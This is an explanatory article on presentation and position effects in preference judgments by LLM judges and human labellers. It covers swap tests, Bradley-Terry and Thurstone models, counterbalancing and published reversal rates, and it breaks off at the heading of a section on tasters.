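# Presentation effects in AI preference judgments and what sensory science recommends

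## What are presentation effects, and how are AI preference judgments collected?

A presentation effect is any change in a judgment caused by how the items are shown or how the question is worded, while the items themselves stay the same. For example, a language model comparing two summaries of a news article might pick summary A when A comes first, then pick summary B when the two are swapped and nothing else changes. It chose the first summary both times, so the two verdicts together give no reason to think either summary is better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on summaries of 200 Guardian science articles in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. When the models had to name a winner, they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. The test needs no answer key because display order cannot change which summary is better,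 so each reversal means at least one of the two verdicts was wrong.

AI developers use judgments like these to rank and train models. Taste testers and psychologists who study how sensation relates to physical stimuli had the same problem long before language models existed. Some of the mathematics now standard in AI training comes from their work.

### From a prompt to a training signal

Collecting a preference judgment starts with a prompt. One or more models write two or more responses to it, and a judge says which is better. The judge may be a labeller (a person paid or recruited for the job) or an LLM judge (a large language model instructed to do the same task).

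*compar:IA* (2026) describes how a website run by the French government collects preferences. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The models' names appear only after the vote. The best-known public leaderboard of this kind works in much the same way, with extra buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that this leaderboard asks for comparisons instead of scores because a large crowd of users will not share one grading standard, but each of them can say which of two answers they like more. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) adds that people can often distinguish two items that they would have put in the same category on a rating scale. However, a paired comparison, unlike a rating of a single response, always has a first slot and a second slot.

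Professional labellers give more detail than a simple vote, but developers mostly discard it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale. The scale had no midpoint, so labellers could not declare a tie. The developers reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert calls interface design for this work "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes to the interface affect what users do.

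A leaderboard turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers also use preference judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

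For each pair, the usual training penalty for the reward model is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where r is the score that the reward model gives to a response and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a probability. The penalty falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. The formula has no term for display order. If a labeller picked a response because it came first, training treats that choice as evidence about the text.

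Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the same preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a reference copy of the model. Errors in the pairs therefore affect it too.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeller with an LLM judge. In Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that started RLAIF, developers give a model a prompt, some written principles and two responses marked (A) and (B), and ask which response fits the principles better. In early versions, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "A" or "B" as its next word. This makes the order and letters of the responses part of the measurement. Designers of judge prompts know this. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models,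 includes an explicit instruction to avoid position biases.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI preference data are low in noise and high in bias. Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of labels, but a consistent preference for the first response cancels only if someone varies which response comes first.

### Position, carryover and framing

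Position bias is a tendency to favour an item because of the place it occupies. The opening example shows it in an LLM judge comparing summaries. For a taster, the place is usually a point in time. Someone who sips two colas in turn, for example, might favour the first, whichever brand it is. Swapping the items exposes the bias. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) explains that a judge that prefers one candidate will still choose it after the swap, but a judge that prefers a slot will choose whichever candidate is now in it.

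Carryover is the influence of an earlier item, or of the judgment on it, on a later judgment. A labeller who has just read several excellent answers may mark down an ordinary one that they would otherwise have passed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this kind of anchoring on earlier items, along with fatigue and boredom, among the ways the sequence of queries can distort labels. Similarly, lemonade seems sharper after a spoonful of honey. Unlike position bias, carryover depends on what the earlier item was. The two are easy to confuse in a tasting of two samples because the second sample always follows another.

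A framing effect is a change in the verdict caused by the wording or format of the question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports one in LLM judges that grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria and possible scores. The judges' results change with the order of the scores and with the order of the criteria. The paper classes this as position bias, which is reasonable, but "framing" is the more useful name because the reordering changes the question and not the response. Scoring responses one at a time therefore does not avoid presentation effects. The organisers of a taste panel make a framing choice when they decide whether to print "no preference" on the ballot. Without that option, tasters who would have ticked it must pick a drink, and their forced picks can change the result.

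Some well-known biases, such as a preference for longer text, are not presentation effects. In Zarei and colleagues' first, uncontrolled comparisons, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. Length is a property of the summary and doesn't change when the summaries switch slots. A judge's preference for length may be undesirable, but rearranging the display will not remove it.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's law

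The Bradley–Terry model converts verdicts such as "A beat B" and "C beat A" into a score for each item. It assumes that each item has an unobserved score, called its latent quality, and that the difference between two items' scores determines how often one beats the other.

The model works in log-odds. If an item wins with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Even chances give log-odds of 0. Agresti (1992), who uses the example of wine-tasters comparing chardonnays two at a time, writes the model in this form: the log-odds that one wine beats another equal the difference between their scores. Suppose response A has a latent quality 0.5 above that of response B. Then

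P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62.

A gap of 0.5 log-odds means A wins 62% of the time, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyzes a real taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of one product. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the four versions' scores until the number of wins they predict for each version matches the actual number. Version 2 scores highest. Nobody tasted versions 3 and 4 against each other, but both were compared with versions 1 and 2, which was enough to place them on one scale, about 0.47 log-odds apart. The model therefore predicts that version 3 would beat version 4 in roughly 62% of tastings. Leaderboards depend on the same kind of inference, since a new AI model need not be compared with every rival.

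Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. As Cattelan notes, two people can give identical preferences even if one likes all the items and the other likes none. A model can therefore rank above its rivals on a preference leaderboard even if none of the models is good.

Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, from 1927, gives nearly the same result by different reasoning. Thurstone, a psychologist who worked on problems such as how people compare weights, supposed that the strength of the sensation an item produces varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around a typical value. A person who compares two items reports whichever sensation is stronger at that moment. The items' order will often change between comparisons if their typical values are similar, but rarely if the values are far apart. In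 the simplest version, Case V, every item's sensations vary by the same amount.

Cattelan uses one formula for both models. The probability that item i beats item j is F(μ_i − μ_j), where μ is an item's worth. This is Thurstone's model if F is the normal cumulative distribution function and the Bradley–Terry model if F is the logistic function. The units differ (a 62% win rate is a gap of 0.50 on the logistic scale and about 0.31 on the normal one), but Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice. A fitted model can also match observed preferences closely. Among 303 Vienna students in Cattelan's data who were choosing where to spend a semester abroad, 186 preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided evenly gives London 66%, and so does the Thurstone model fitted to six universities at once.

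Thurstone soon applied his method to things with no physical measure, such as attitudes to capital punishment. Asking which of two chatbot answers is more helpful extends the method in the same way. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the other model, now called Bradley-Terry, for chess tournaments in 1929, but Bradley came to paired comparisons through sensory testing. His 1952 paper with Milton Terry includes an example in which two tasters judged roast pork from pigs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, while the other taster chose it in 7 of 10. Pooling their results nearly hid this disagreement.

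AI preference training thus already uses mathematics developed for comparing sensations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores supplied by a neural network. The same text warns against taking the model literally, because real labels also reflect fatigue and task instructions. The basic model has no term for such influences, so their effects on choices end up in the quality scores unless the analyst adds something like an order term.

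### Presentation as part of the experiment

Psychophysics studies how physical stimuli, such as a weight or a tone, relate to what people sense and report. Sensory science applies similar methods to food, drink and other products that people judge by taste, smell, touch, sight or hearing. Both fields measure people's judgments, and experimenters can't collect those without presenting something in some order and asking some question. People's senses of taste and smell also tire, which Bradley gives as a reason for comparing few samples at a time. Bradley also notes that the statistician Henry Scheffé published an analysis of paired comparisons in 1952 that allowed for order effects. Experimenters in these fields record the presentation order as part of the design, as a chemist would record the temperature.

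The worst design uses a fixed display order. If a laboratory compares ten new models with one baseline and always displays the baseline first, the baseline may win often because it is strong or because the judge favors the first position, and no analysis of those votes can distinguish these explanations. This follows from a condition that *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves for the Bradley–Terry model with display order included. Once the comparisons link all the models, the simplest way to meet the condition is to show at least one pair in both orders.

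Randomising means letting chance decide the order for each judgment. It takes no extra work, and over many judgments each item will appear in each slot about half the time. Over a few judgments, the split can be uneven. If ten judges compare the same two responses and a coin decides the order for each judge, the split will be 7–3 or more uneven about one time in three. Suppose the responses are equally good and the judges pick whichever they see first 60% of the time. At a 7–3 split, the response shown first more often will win 54% of the votes on average.

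Counterbalancing removes the luck by showing each item equally often in each position, here five times first and five times second, so two equal responses are again each expected to win 50% of the time. It requires extra judgments, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that combining the verdicts from both orders cancels pure position-following, as intended, but also weakens the preferences being measured.

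It also requires showing each pair at least twice. If a dataset has only one judgment per pair, each response appeared in only one position, and randomising only determined which responses got the better position.

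## How much does position sway AI judges?

In published tests, swapping the order of two responses changed an AI judge's verdict on between less than a tenth and more than four-fifths of pairs. The rate depends on the judge, the material, how close the two responses are in quality and how researchers count changed verdicts. Some of the verdicts would have changed even without a swap.

### The swap test

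In the swap test, the judge compares each pair twice, once in each display order. If the judge must name a winner each time, each pair has three possible outcomes: the same response wins twice, the first slot wins twice, or the second slot wins twice.

The reversal rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order is swapped. The same-position rate is the share in which the judge picks the same slot both times. The two are equal when the judge must name a winner. They can differ when the judge may call a tie, because it can do so in one order and name a winner in the other. For example, when Zarei and colleagues allowed ties and put the news article before the summaries, GPT-5-mini picked the same slot twice on 12.8% of pairs, but its verdict changed in some way on 39.2%. Papers report both kinds of number under similar names.

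The direction of the bias is the share of pairs in which the first slot wins twice minus the share in which the second slot does. Repeat stability needs a separate test, in which the researcher sends the same prompt again with the order unchanged and counts how often the verdict stays the same.

A judge can have no direction at all and still reverse many verdicts. Here are three invented judges, each of which compares 100 pairs in both orders:

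| Judge | Same response wins twice | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Reversal rate | First slot's share of all verdicts | Verdicts that change on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| Y | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Z | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 50% | 40% |

Counting how often each judge picks the first slot reveals a bias in judge X, which picks it 70% of the time. The same count would show no bias in Y or Z, although they reverse their verdicts on just as many pairs when the order is swapped. Only repeating the same prompts distinguishes Y from Z. Y always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so order must have caused its reversals, with Y favouring the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Z's verdicts change just as often when the order stays the same, so position doesn't cause its reversals.

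### Separating position from noise

A little algebra shows how to compare the two tests. Suppose response A wins with probability a when it comes first and probability b when it comes second, and each call to the judge is independent. Then:

- the chance of a reversal is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b;
- the chance that two identical calls disagree, averaged over the two orders, is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b).

The judge's reversal rate when the order is swapped exceeds its disagreement rate on repeats by (a − b)², where a is A's chance of winning when shown first and b is its chance when shown second. If order has no effect, a equals b and the two rates match. If A wins 80% of the time when first and 40% when second, the judge reverses 56% of the time and disagrees with itself on repeats 40% of the time. The difference is (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

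The direction measure, by contrast, is the chance that the first slot wins twice minus the chance that the second slot wins twice, which equals exactly a − b. Noise adds equally to both chances, so it cannot create a difference between them.

Zarei and colleagues ran both tests. Their main experiment covered 1,200 pairs of summaries, and they then sent the prompts for 50 of the 200 articles three more times without changing anything. These are their results for forced choices with the summaries placed before the article:

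| Judge | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Reversal rate | Verdicts that change on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 14.9% |

Position clearly explains most of GPT-4o-mini's reversals, since its verdicts hardly ever change when the same comparison is repeated. GPT-OSS-120b is harder to interpret because about 15 of its 24 points of reversal would appear even without swapping the order. The remaining nine points (six to eleven, depending on the run) correspond to a typical shift of around 30 percentage points in a summary's chance of winning. The signed average shift is only one point, so order helps the first summary on some pairs and the second on others. GPT-OSS-120b is therefore a mixture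 of judges Y and Z.

The last two judges in the table reason before they answer. Their verdicts varied even though the researchers had asked for the least random settings available. A temperature of 0, the usual setting for minimizing randomness, does not guarantee identical answers.

Position bias can also vary between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses January 2025 experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, paper or film. GPT-3.5 judged one set of film summaries twice on the same day, picking the first summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. A single run could therefore have suggested either an extreme preference for the second slot or no preference.

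### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues documented position bias in LLM judges in 2023, in the paper that introduced MT-Bench. Zarei and colleagues cite that paper among the studies in which judges most often favoured the first response. Later researchers adopted the MT-Bench paper's basic measure, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner after the two responses swap positions.

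Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied this on a much larger scale in *Judging the Judges*, with 15 judges and over 150,000 evaluations. The judges included GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. On MT-Bench's 80 questions, each judge compared answers from 30 models with those from one fixed baseline model. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark, each judge compared the work of ten models with a human baseline.

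The study uses three metrics. Repetition stability is the share of repeated trials that give the most common answer. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict when the two responses swap positions. Preference fairness runs from −1, if the first slot wins every pair in both orders, to +1, if the second slot does. For two responses, its published formula reduces to the number of pairs in which the second slot wins in both orders, minus the number in which the first slot does, divided by the total number of pairs.

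On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had a repetition stability of 0.97 and a position consistency of 0.82, but these numbers are on different scales. Each stability test had three trials, and a two-to-one split scores 0.67, so an average of 0.97 means that about 9% of prompts produced a split. Two repeats would therefore disagree about 6% of the time, while GPT-4's verdict changed 18% of the time when the answers were swapped. This supports the paper's conclusion that random variation does not explain the bias of the capable judges.

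The direction of the judges' position bias varied more between benchmarks than their consistency did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither slot by much on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second on DevBench (0.22). GPT-4 went from 0.02 on MT-Bench to −0.13 on DevBench, favouring the first slot. Claude 3 Haiku had the worst result. It kept its verdict on only 23% of DevBench pairs, and its fairness score of 0.75 means that nearly all its changed verdicts favoured the second slot. A high consistency score can also be uninformative, as with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 0.92 on DevBench but failed to return a usable verdict on 96% of the prompts.

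### Close pairs reverse most

Shi and colleagues found that position matters most when two responses are similar in quality, while prompt length has little influence. That makes sense, since a small bias would change a close decision more easily than a clear one. However, they measured the quality gap and the judge's consistency from the same verdicts. They computed each model's win rate against the baseline, counted every reversed pair as half a win, and took the distance from 50% as the gap. A judge that reversed every pair would give every model a win rate of 50% and a gap of zero, however good or bad the answers were. The method would therefore produce some of the reported relationship even if real quality gaps had no effect.

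A later study avoids this problem by using human ratings to measure the quality gap. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) gave six small judges 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with human grades. GPT-5.4-mini's verdict stayed the same on 66% of the closest quarter of passage pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 57% and 96%. All six judges showed the same pattern on both sets of texts, which is much stronger evidence that verdicts reverse more often when the texts are close in quality.

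Text similarity is a poor predictor of which verdicts will reverse, because texts that say nearly the same thing can differ in quality and very different texts can be equally good. Zarei and colleagues measured how much the two summaries in each pair resembled each other and found almost no difference between pairs whose verdicts reversed and pairs whose verdicts didn't.

Brocai and Becker also argue that researchers worry too much about reversal rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected verdict is only about 1.1 times as likely as the opposite one when the gap in latent quality is 0.1, but 20 times as likely when the gap is 3, so a wrong verdict distorts the ranking much more when the gap is large. Reversals mostly occur on close pairs, where they distort the ranking least. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the passage pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their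 final rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69).

This is a good argument about rankings built from both orders, where a pair whose verdict flips with the order amounts to a tie. It is much weaker when each pair is shown only once, because the response in the favoured slot then wins such pairs. It is also weaker when the close pairs matter most, as on a leaderboard where the top models are nearly equal. Brocai and Becker accept this last point.

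### Measurements from 2026

The most lopsided result comes from *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026), which tested three judges on pairs of summaries at temperature 0. Order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot in both orders on 794 of them and the first slot in both orders on one, while the other 113 fitted neither pattern. The second slot therefore won 99.87% of the pairs where the judge chose the same slot both times. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second slot, by 273 pairs to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the weakest position preference, at 68 pairs to 38.

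The paper has no repeat test, but noise could not produce a split of 794 to 1. It also fits a Bradley–Terry-type model that accounts for order and ties. It estimates that when two summaries are equally good and the judge picks a winner, Claude Haiku 4.5 picks the first summary about 1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 45%.

A larger group of judges favoured the first slot. In *PRIMEAPE* (November 2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges gave separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie. On average, the first slot won in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in 4.2%. The verdict stayed the same in 64.8% of comparisons when the order was swapped. In the remaining 16% or so, a judge called a tie in one order and named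 a winner in the other.

The judges behind these averages differ widely. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first slot in both orders in 45.7% of comparisons and kept the same verdict when the order was swapped in only 31.1%. GPT-5 leaned slightly toward the second slot, choosing it in both orders 6.1% of the time and the first slot 1.0% of the time, and kept 83.2% of its verdicts. Qwen3-32B is a real example of a judge with almost no average bias, at 4.9% for the first slot and 5.7% for the second, but it kept just 68.1% of its verdicts. Each judge ran only once in each order, so these results cannot show whether Qwen3-32B is closer to judge Y or judge Z.

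The bias in PRIMEAPE also varied with the question, and was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness. It was more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Language may not be the reason, because the English set had extra tasks and older responses.

Much higher reversal rates appear in Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, a June benchmark of long documents. Two of its datasets use paired comparison: creative writing, with texts of about 3,500 tokens on average, and medical systematic reviews, with about 4,800. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The paper counts a pair as inconsistent if the judge picks the same slot in both orders:

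| Judge | Creative writing | Systematic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |

A judge that flipped a coin for every verdict would be inconsistent on about 50% of pairs, and noise alone can't push the expected rate higher. Position must therefore have a large effect on GPT-4o-mini, which was inconsistent on 78.7% of creative writing pairs. GPT-5.2's 55.6% on the review dataset is less clear evidence of a position effect, because the dataset has only 90 pairs and the paper reports no repeats. Either way, GPT-5.2 gave no usable preference on more than half of those pairs.

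A judge with a low rate in this table can still be inaccurate, because the swap test doesn't detect a judge that makes the same wrong choice in both orders. The benchmark also measures agreement with human experts, averaged over the two orders. Each reversed pair therefore counts as half right, which makes it possible to calculate how often the judge agreed with the experts when it kept its choice. On creative writing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept its choice on only 100 of 263 pairs, but agreed with the experts on about 72% of those. Kimi-K2.6 kept its choice on 235 pairs and agreed on about 57%. On the medical reviews, GPT-5.2 kept its choice on 40 pairs and agreed with the experts on only about 12.

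### Direction and capability

The favoured slot varies between the judges in these studies, and can vary within a single model. Llama 3.1 70B mostly favours the first slot in PRIMEAPE, while Claude Haiku 4.5 overwhelmingly favours the second in BayesJudge. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed a verdict in Brocai and Becker's study, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the reading passages and 3% on the student essays. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from favouring the second slot to the first when the article moved from below the summaries to above them. With the article above, the first slot won twice on 52.3% of pairs and the second on 1.0%.

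The size of the effect also changes with the material. DeepSeek-V4-Flash looked nearly neutral in BayesJudge, yet it picked the same slot twice on 62% of the creative-writing pairs. So a developer has to measure a model's bias with the prompt and kind of text they will use, rather than subtracting a published figure.

More capable judges often do better, but not reliably. In PRIMEAPE, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each kept about 87% of their verdicts, while the weakest small models kept between 31% and 44%. Elsewhere the pattern breaks down:

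- GPT-4o was less consistent than the older GPT-4 on MT-Bench, at 0.76 against 0.82.
- Llama 3.3 70B was more consistent than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks.
- GPT-5.4-nano kept more verdicts than the larger GPT-5.4-mini on student essays, at 79% against 73%.
- Qwen3-32B reversed more pairs of long documents with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

How often a judge reverses its preference when the order changes may depend as much on which models wrote the responses as on which model judges them. As models improve, their answers to ordinary prompts become harder to tell apart, and reversals are most common in close pairs. A better judge could easily reverse as often as its predecessor if the pairs it compares are closer. In *LLMAdBench* (September 2026), a benchmark of chatbot answers that contain advertising, all eight judges were sensitive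 to order.

The 2026 papers mostly test small, cheap or older models, which are popular as judges because evaluation takes so many calls. They do not include the flagship models from the second half of the year. Those models may well be less swayed by position, but the results so far don't justify assuming so without testing them.

### Lists of more than two

Some judges pick the best of several responses or rank a whole list. Shi and colleagues tested judges on lists of three responses, rotating each list so that every response appeared once in each position. GPT-4o chose the same winner in all three rotations 68% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 55% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%. All four had scored higher on pairs, but the three-response test is harder, because a judge choosing at random would pass it one time in nine, compared with one time in two for pairs.

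*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) covers longer lists. Three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) ranked films or books for a user from lists of 15, 25 or 50 candidates. The researchers gave each list to the model in 20 different orders. They read the rankings directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each candidate, so the same input always gave the same ranking and any change came from the order.

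Reshuffling a list of 25 candidates changed how the models ordered about 15% of item pairs in the best case (Llama-3.2-3B on books) and 21% in the worst (Qwen2.5-7B on films). Llama-3.2-3B also put items from the start of the input in its top five less often than later items.

STELLA, one of the corrections the researchers tested, largely evened out each input position's chance of reaching the top when Llama-3.2-3B ranked films. But the rankings then depended much more on how the films were shuffled. Disagreement between shuffles rose from about 18% of film pairs to 44%, close to the 50% expected from random rankings.

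## Do human labellers and tasters favour a position too?

Tasters often show a position bias, and they usually favour the sample they try first. Direct tests of people who label AI outputs suggest a smaller effect than in many LLM judges, but there are so few tests, and they differ so much, that they don't give a reliable number. The best-known figures for labellers don't distinguish a preference for a position from a difference in the responses shown there.

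### Two explanations for one gap

For HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset for training reward models, NVIDIA had three to five labellers judge each task. They read a prompt and two responses, rated each response, then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both responses but could not call a tie. NVIDIA then averaged the three verdicts that agreed most. Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, while the rest averaged out to no preference (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). With about 9,000 tasks, a gap of 5.1 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

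The paper gives two possible reasons. Labellers may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The totals fit both. Suppose every task pairs a stronger model with a weaker one, the stronger model wins 70% of the time, and labellers ignore position completely. If the stronger model fills the second slot in 58% of tasks, Response 2 wins

0.58 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.30 ≈ 53%

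of the time. That is also its share of the decided tasks in HelpSteer2-Preference. A modest position bias with the models evenly placed would give the same 53%.

Counterbalancing rules out uneven placement of the models. If the stronger model appears second in exactly half the tasks, Response 2 should win 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 50%, and anything above that must come from position. Choosing the order by coin flip for each task would have been enough, since across 9,000 tasks chance would rarely move the stronger model's share of second slots more than a percentage point from half. NVIDIA was already paying for at least three verdicts per task, so it could have shown some labellers the reverse order without buying more labels.

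Other details in the paper don't settle the matter. In separate helpfulness ratings, labellers scored Response 2 higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 higher in 33.9%. This could be because the second responses were better or because labellers were biased towards them. The breakdown by strength of preference is more suggestive, though still weak evidence. Most of the gap comes from tasks where the winner was only "slightly better" (18.5% for Response 2, 14.8% for Response 1). If stronger models caused the gap, it should be at least as visible among clear wins. A gap concentrated in near-ties looks more like labellers choosing by position because they couldn't record a tie.

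Wang and colleagues call the bias small compared with the 25% to 75% found in LLM judges, but the figures aren't comparable. Those for LLM judges come from swap tests, which also count reversals that cancel out in totals like NVIDIA's.

NVIDIA's next dataset has the same problem on a larger scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average preference of −0.003 across 40,476 tasks, on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to +3 (Response 2 much better). The average for the 8,857 coding tasks is −0.128, about six standard errors towards Response 1, but small averages towards Response 2 in the remaining tasks cancel it out. The paper again names uneven placement of the models and labeller bias as possible causes.

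### Randomising after the vote

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) seems to show that people have no position bias while LLM judges do. The study combined 27,734 comparisons from three public datasets of human preferences and had three LLM judges decide the same pairs. People preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 52.1% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%.

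The figure for people does not show whether they favoured a position, because the researchers randomly assigned the responses to new slots after people had voted. Someone who had always clicked the left-hand response would still come out at about 50%. The LLM figures do test for position bias, since the judges read the responses in the new order. Testing people for it would require the order in which the responses originally appeared on their screens.

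### Swap tests on people

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested whether swapping the order of two answers changed people's verdicts. Workers in India used smartphones to compare answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages, and could call a tie. The researchers showed each model equally often in each position and repeated a random 10% of the pairs, nearly 2,000, with the answers swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same for over 90% of the repeated pairs.

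This is the best evidence that labellers can be fairly resistant to position, but the 90% probably overstates their consistency. Each verdict was a majority vote of three people, which hides some individual inconsistency. Many of the pairs were also easy to judge, because the study compared leading models with small ones that wrote poorly in these languages. GPT-4 kept over 90% of its verdicts on the same material, compared with 82% on MT-Bench in Shi and colleagues' study.

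Crowd workers did much worse in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Seventy-five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each judged 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The paper reports only the slot that workers favoured more, which they chose both times on 20% of pairs. Random choices would give about 25% for each slot. The workers' total reversal rate was therefore between 20% and 40%. A rate of 20% would mean that nearly all the reversals favoured one slot, while 40% would mean that they favoured neither and could have been noise. The paper concludes that people are less biased than LLM judges on average, although GPT-4 chose its favoured slot both times on 17% of pairs, slightly less often than the workers did.

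Memory makes these tests harder to run on people than on models. A person who sees a pair again may remember their earlier verdict and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. For this reason, *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation evaluation, measured position bias only in LLM judges and left human position bias as an open problem. Giving the swapped pair to a different person avoids this, but a changed verdict may then reflect a difference between the two people. Over many pairs, this method can still measure the average effect of position.

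### Several translations on one screen

Labellers sometimes score several outputs at once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators evaluate Japanese translations of 38 English documents. Each document had nine translations by AI systems and one by a human. The translators saw one to four translations per screen, marked the errors in each and scored it from 0 to 100. The researchers shuffled the order and found that scores differed very little between positions.

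A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. The best and worst systems were at least 16 points apart, so the half-point drop would rarely change a ranking unless the systems were almost level.

These were good conditions for avoiding position bias. The translators had to read every translation closely to mark errors, and they could go back and change their scores. Someone voting quickly on two chatbot answers may behave differently. There were also few translators, and the paper lists only six answers to an exit question about how many translations they could handle at once.

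### Opposite biases in different people

Labellers who pick the first response 50% of the time on average can still have large individual position biases. If one labeller picks it 70% of the time and another picks it 30% of the time, their average is 50%, but many of their labels still depend on position.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, found crowd workers who favoured one side. Their model treats each judgment as the sum of the difference between two items' scores, the worker's preference for the left or right side, and noise. It assumes that most workers have no side preference, and the method limits how many unbiased workers it flags by mistake. In a dataset of comparisons of people's ages, it flagged 17 workers, of whom eleven clicked left more often and six clicked right more often. One clicked left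 all 63 times, and another clicked right all 30 times. Others were less obvious, such as a worker with 74 clicks on the left and 25 on the right. Xu and colleagues suggest that some people favour one side only when they are tired or the pair is confusing, which a quick look at their answers would not reveal.

Their method doesn't require anyone to see the same pair twice, so memory is not a problem. It needs random placement and a record of who made each judgment, which item was on which side and which one won. The published figures on people who judge AI outputs are less detailed. NVIDIA's papers pool all their labellers, Watts and colleagues break their results down by language, and Koo and colleagues average over workers. Only Xu and colleagues give counts for each person, and their workers weren't judging AI outputs.

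Even with a full record, most labellers may have made too few judgments to be checked individually for bias. More than 6,400 people labelled HelpSteer3-Preference, averaging roughly 20 to 30 judgments each. In 25 judgments, an unbiased person will pick the same slot at least 18 times about 4% of the time, so a labeller would look unusual only after favouring one slot in around 72% of judgments. Researchers could still learn whether such biases are common by checking whether the share of first-slot picks varies more between labellers than chance would predict.

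### Tasters usually prefer the first sample

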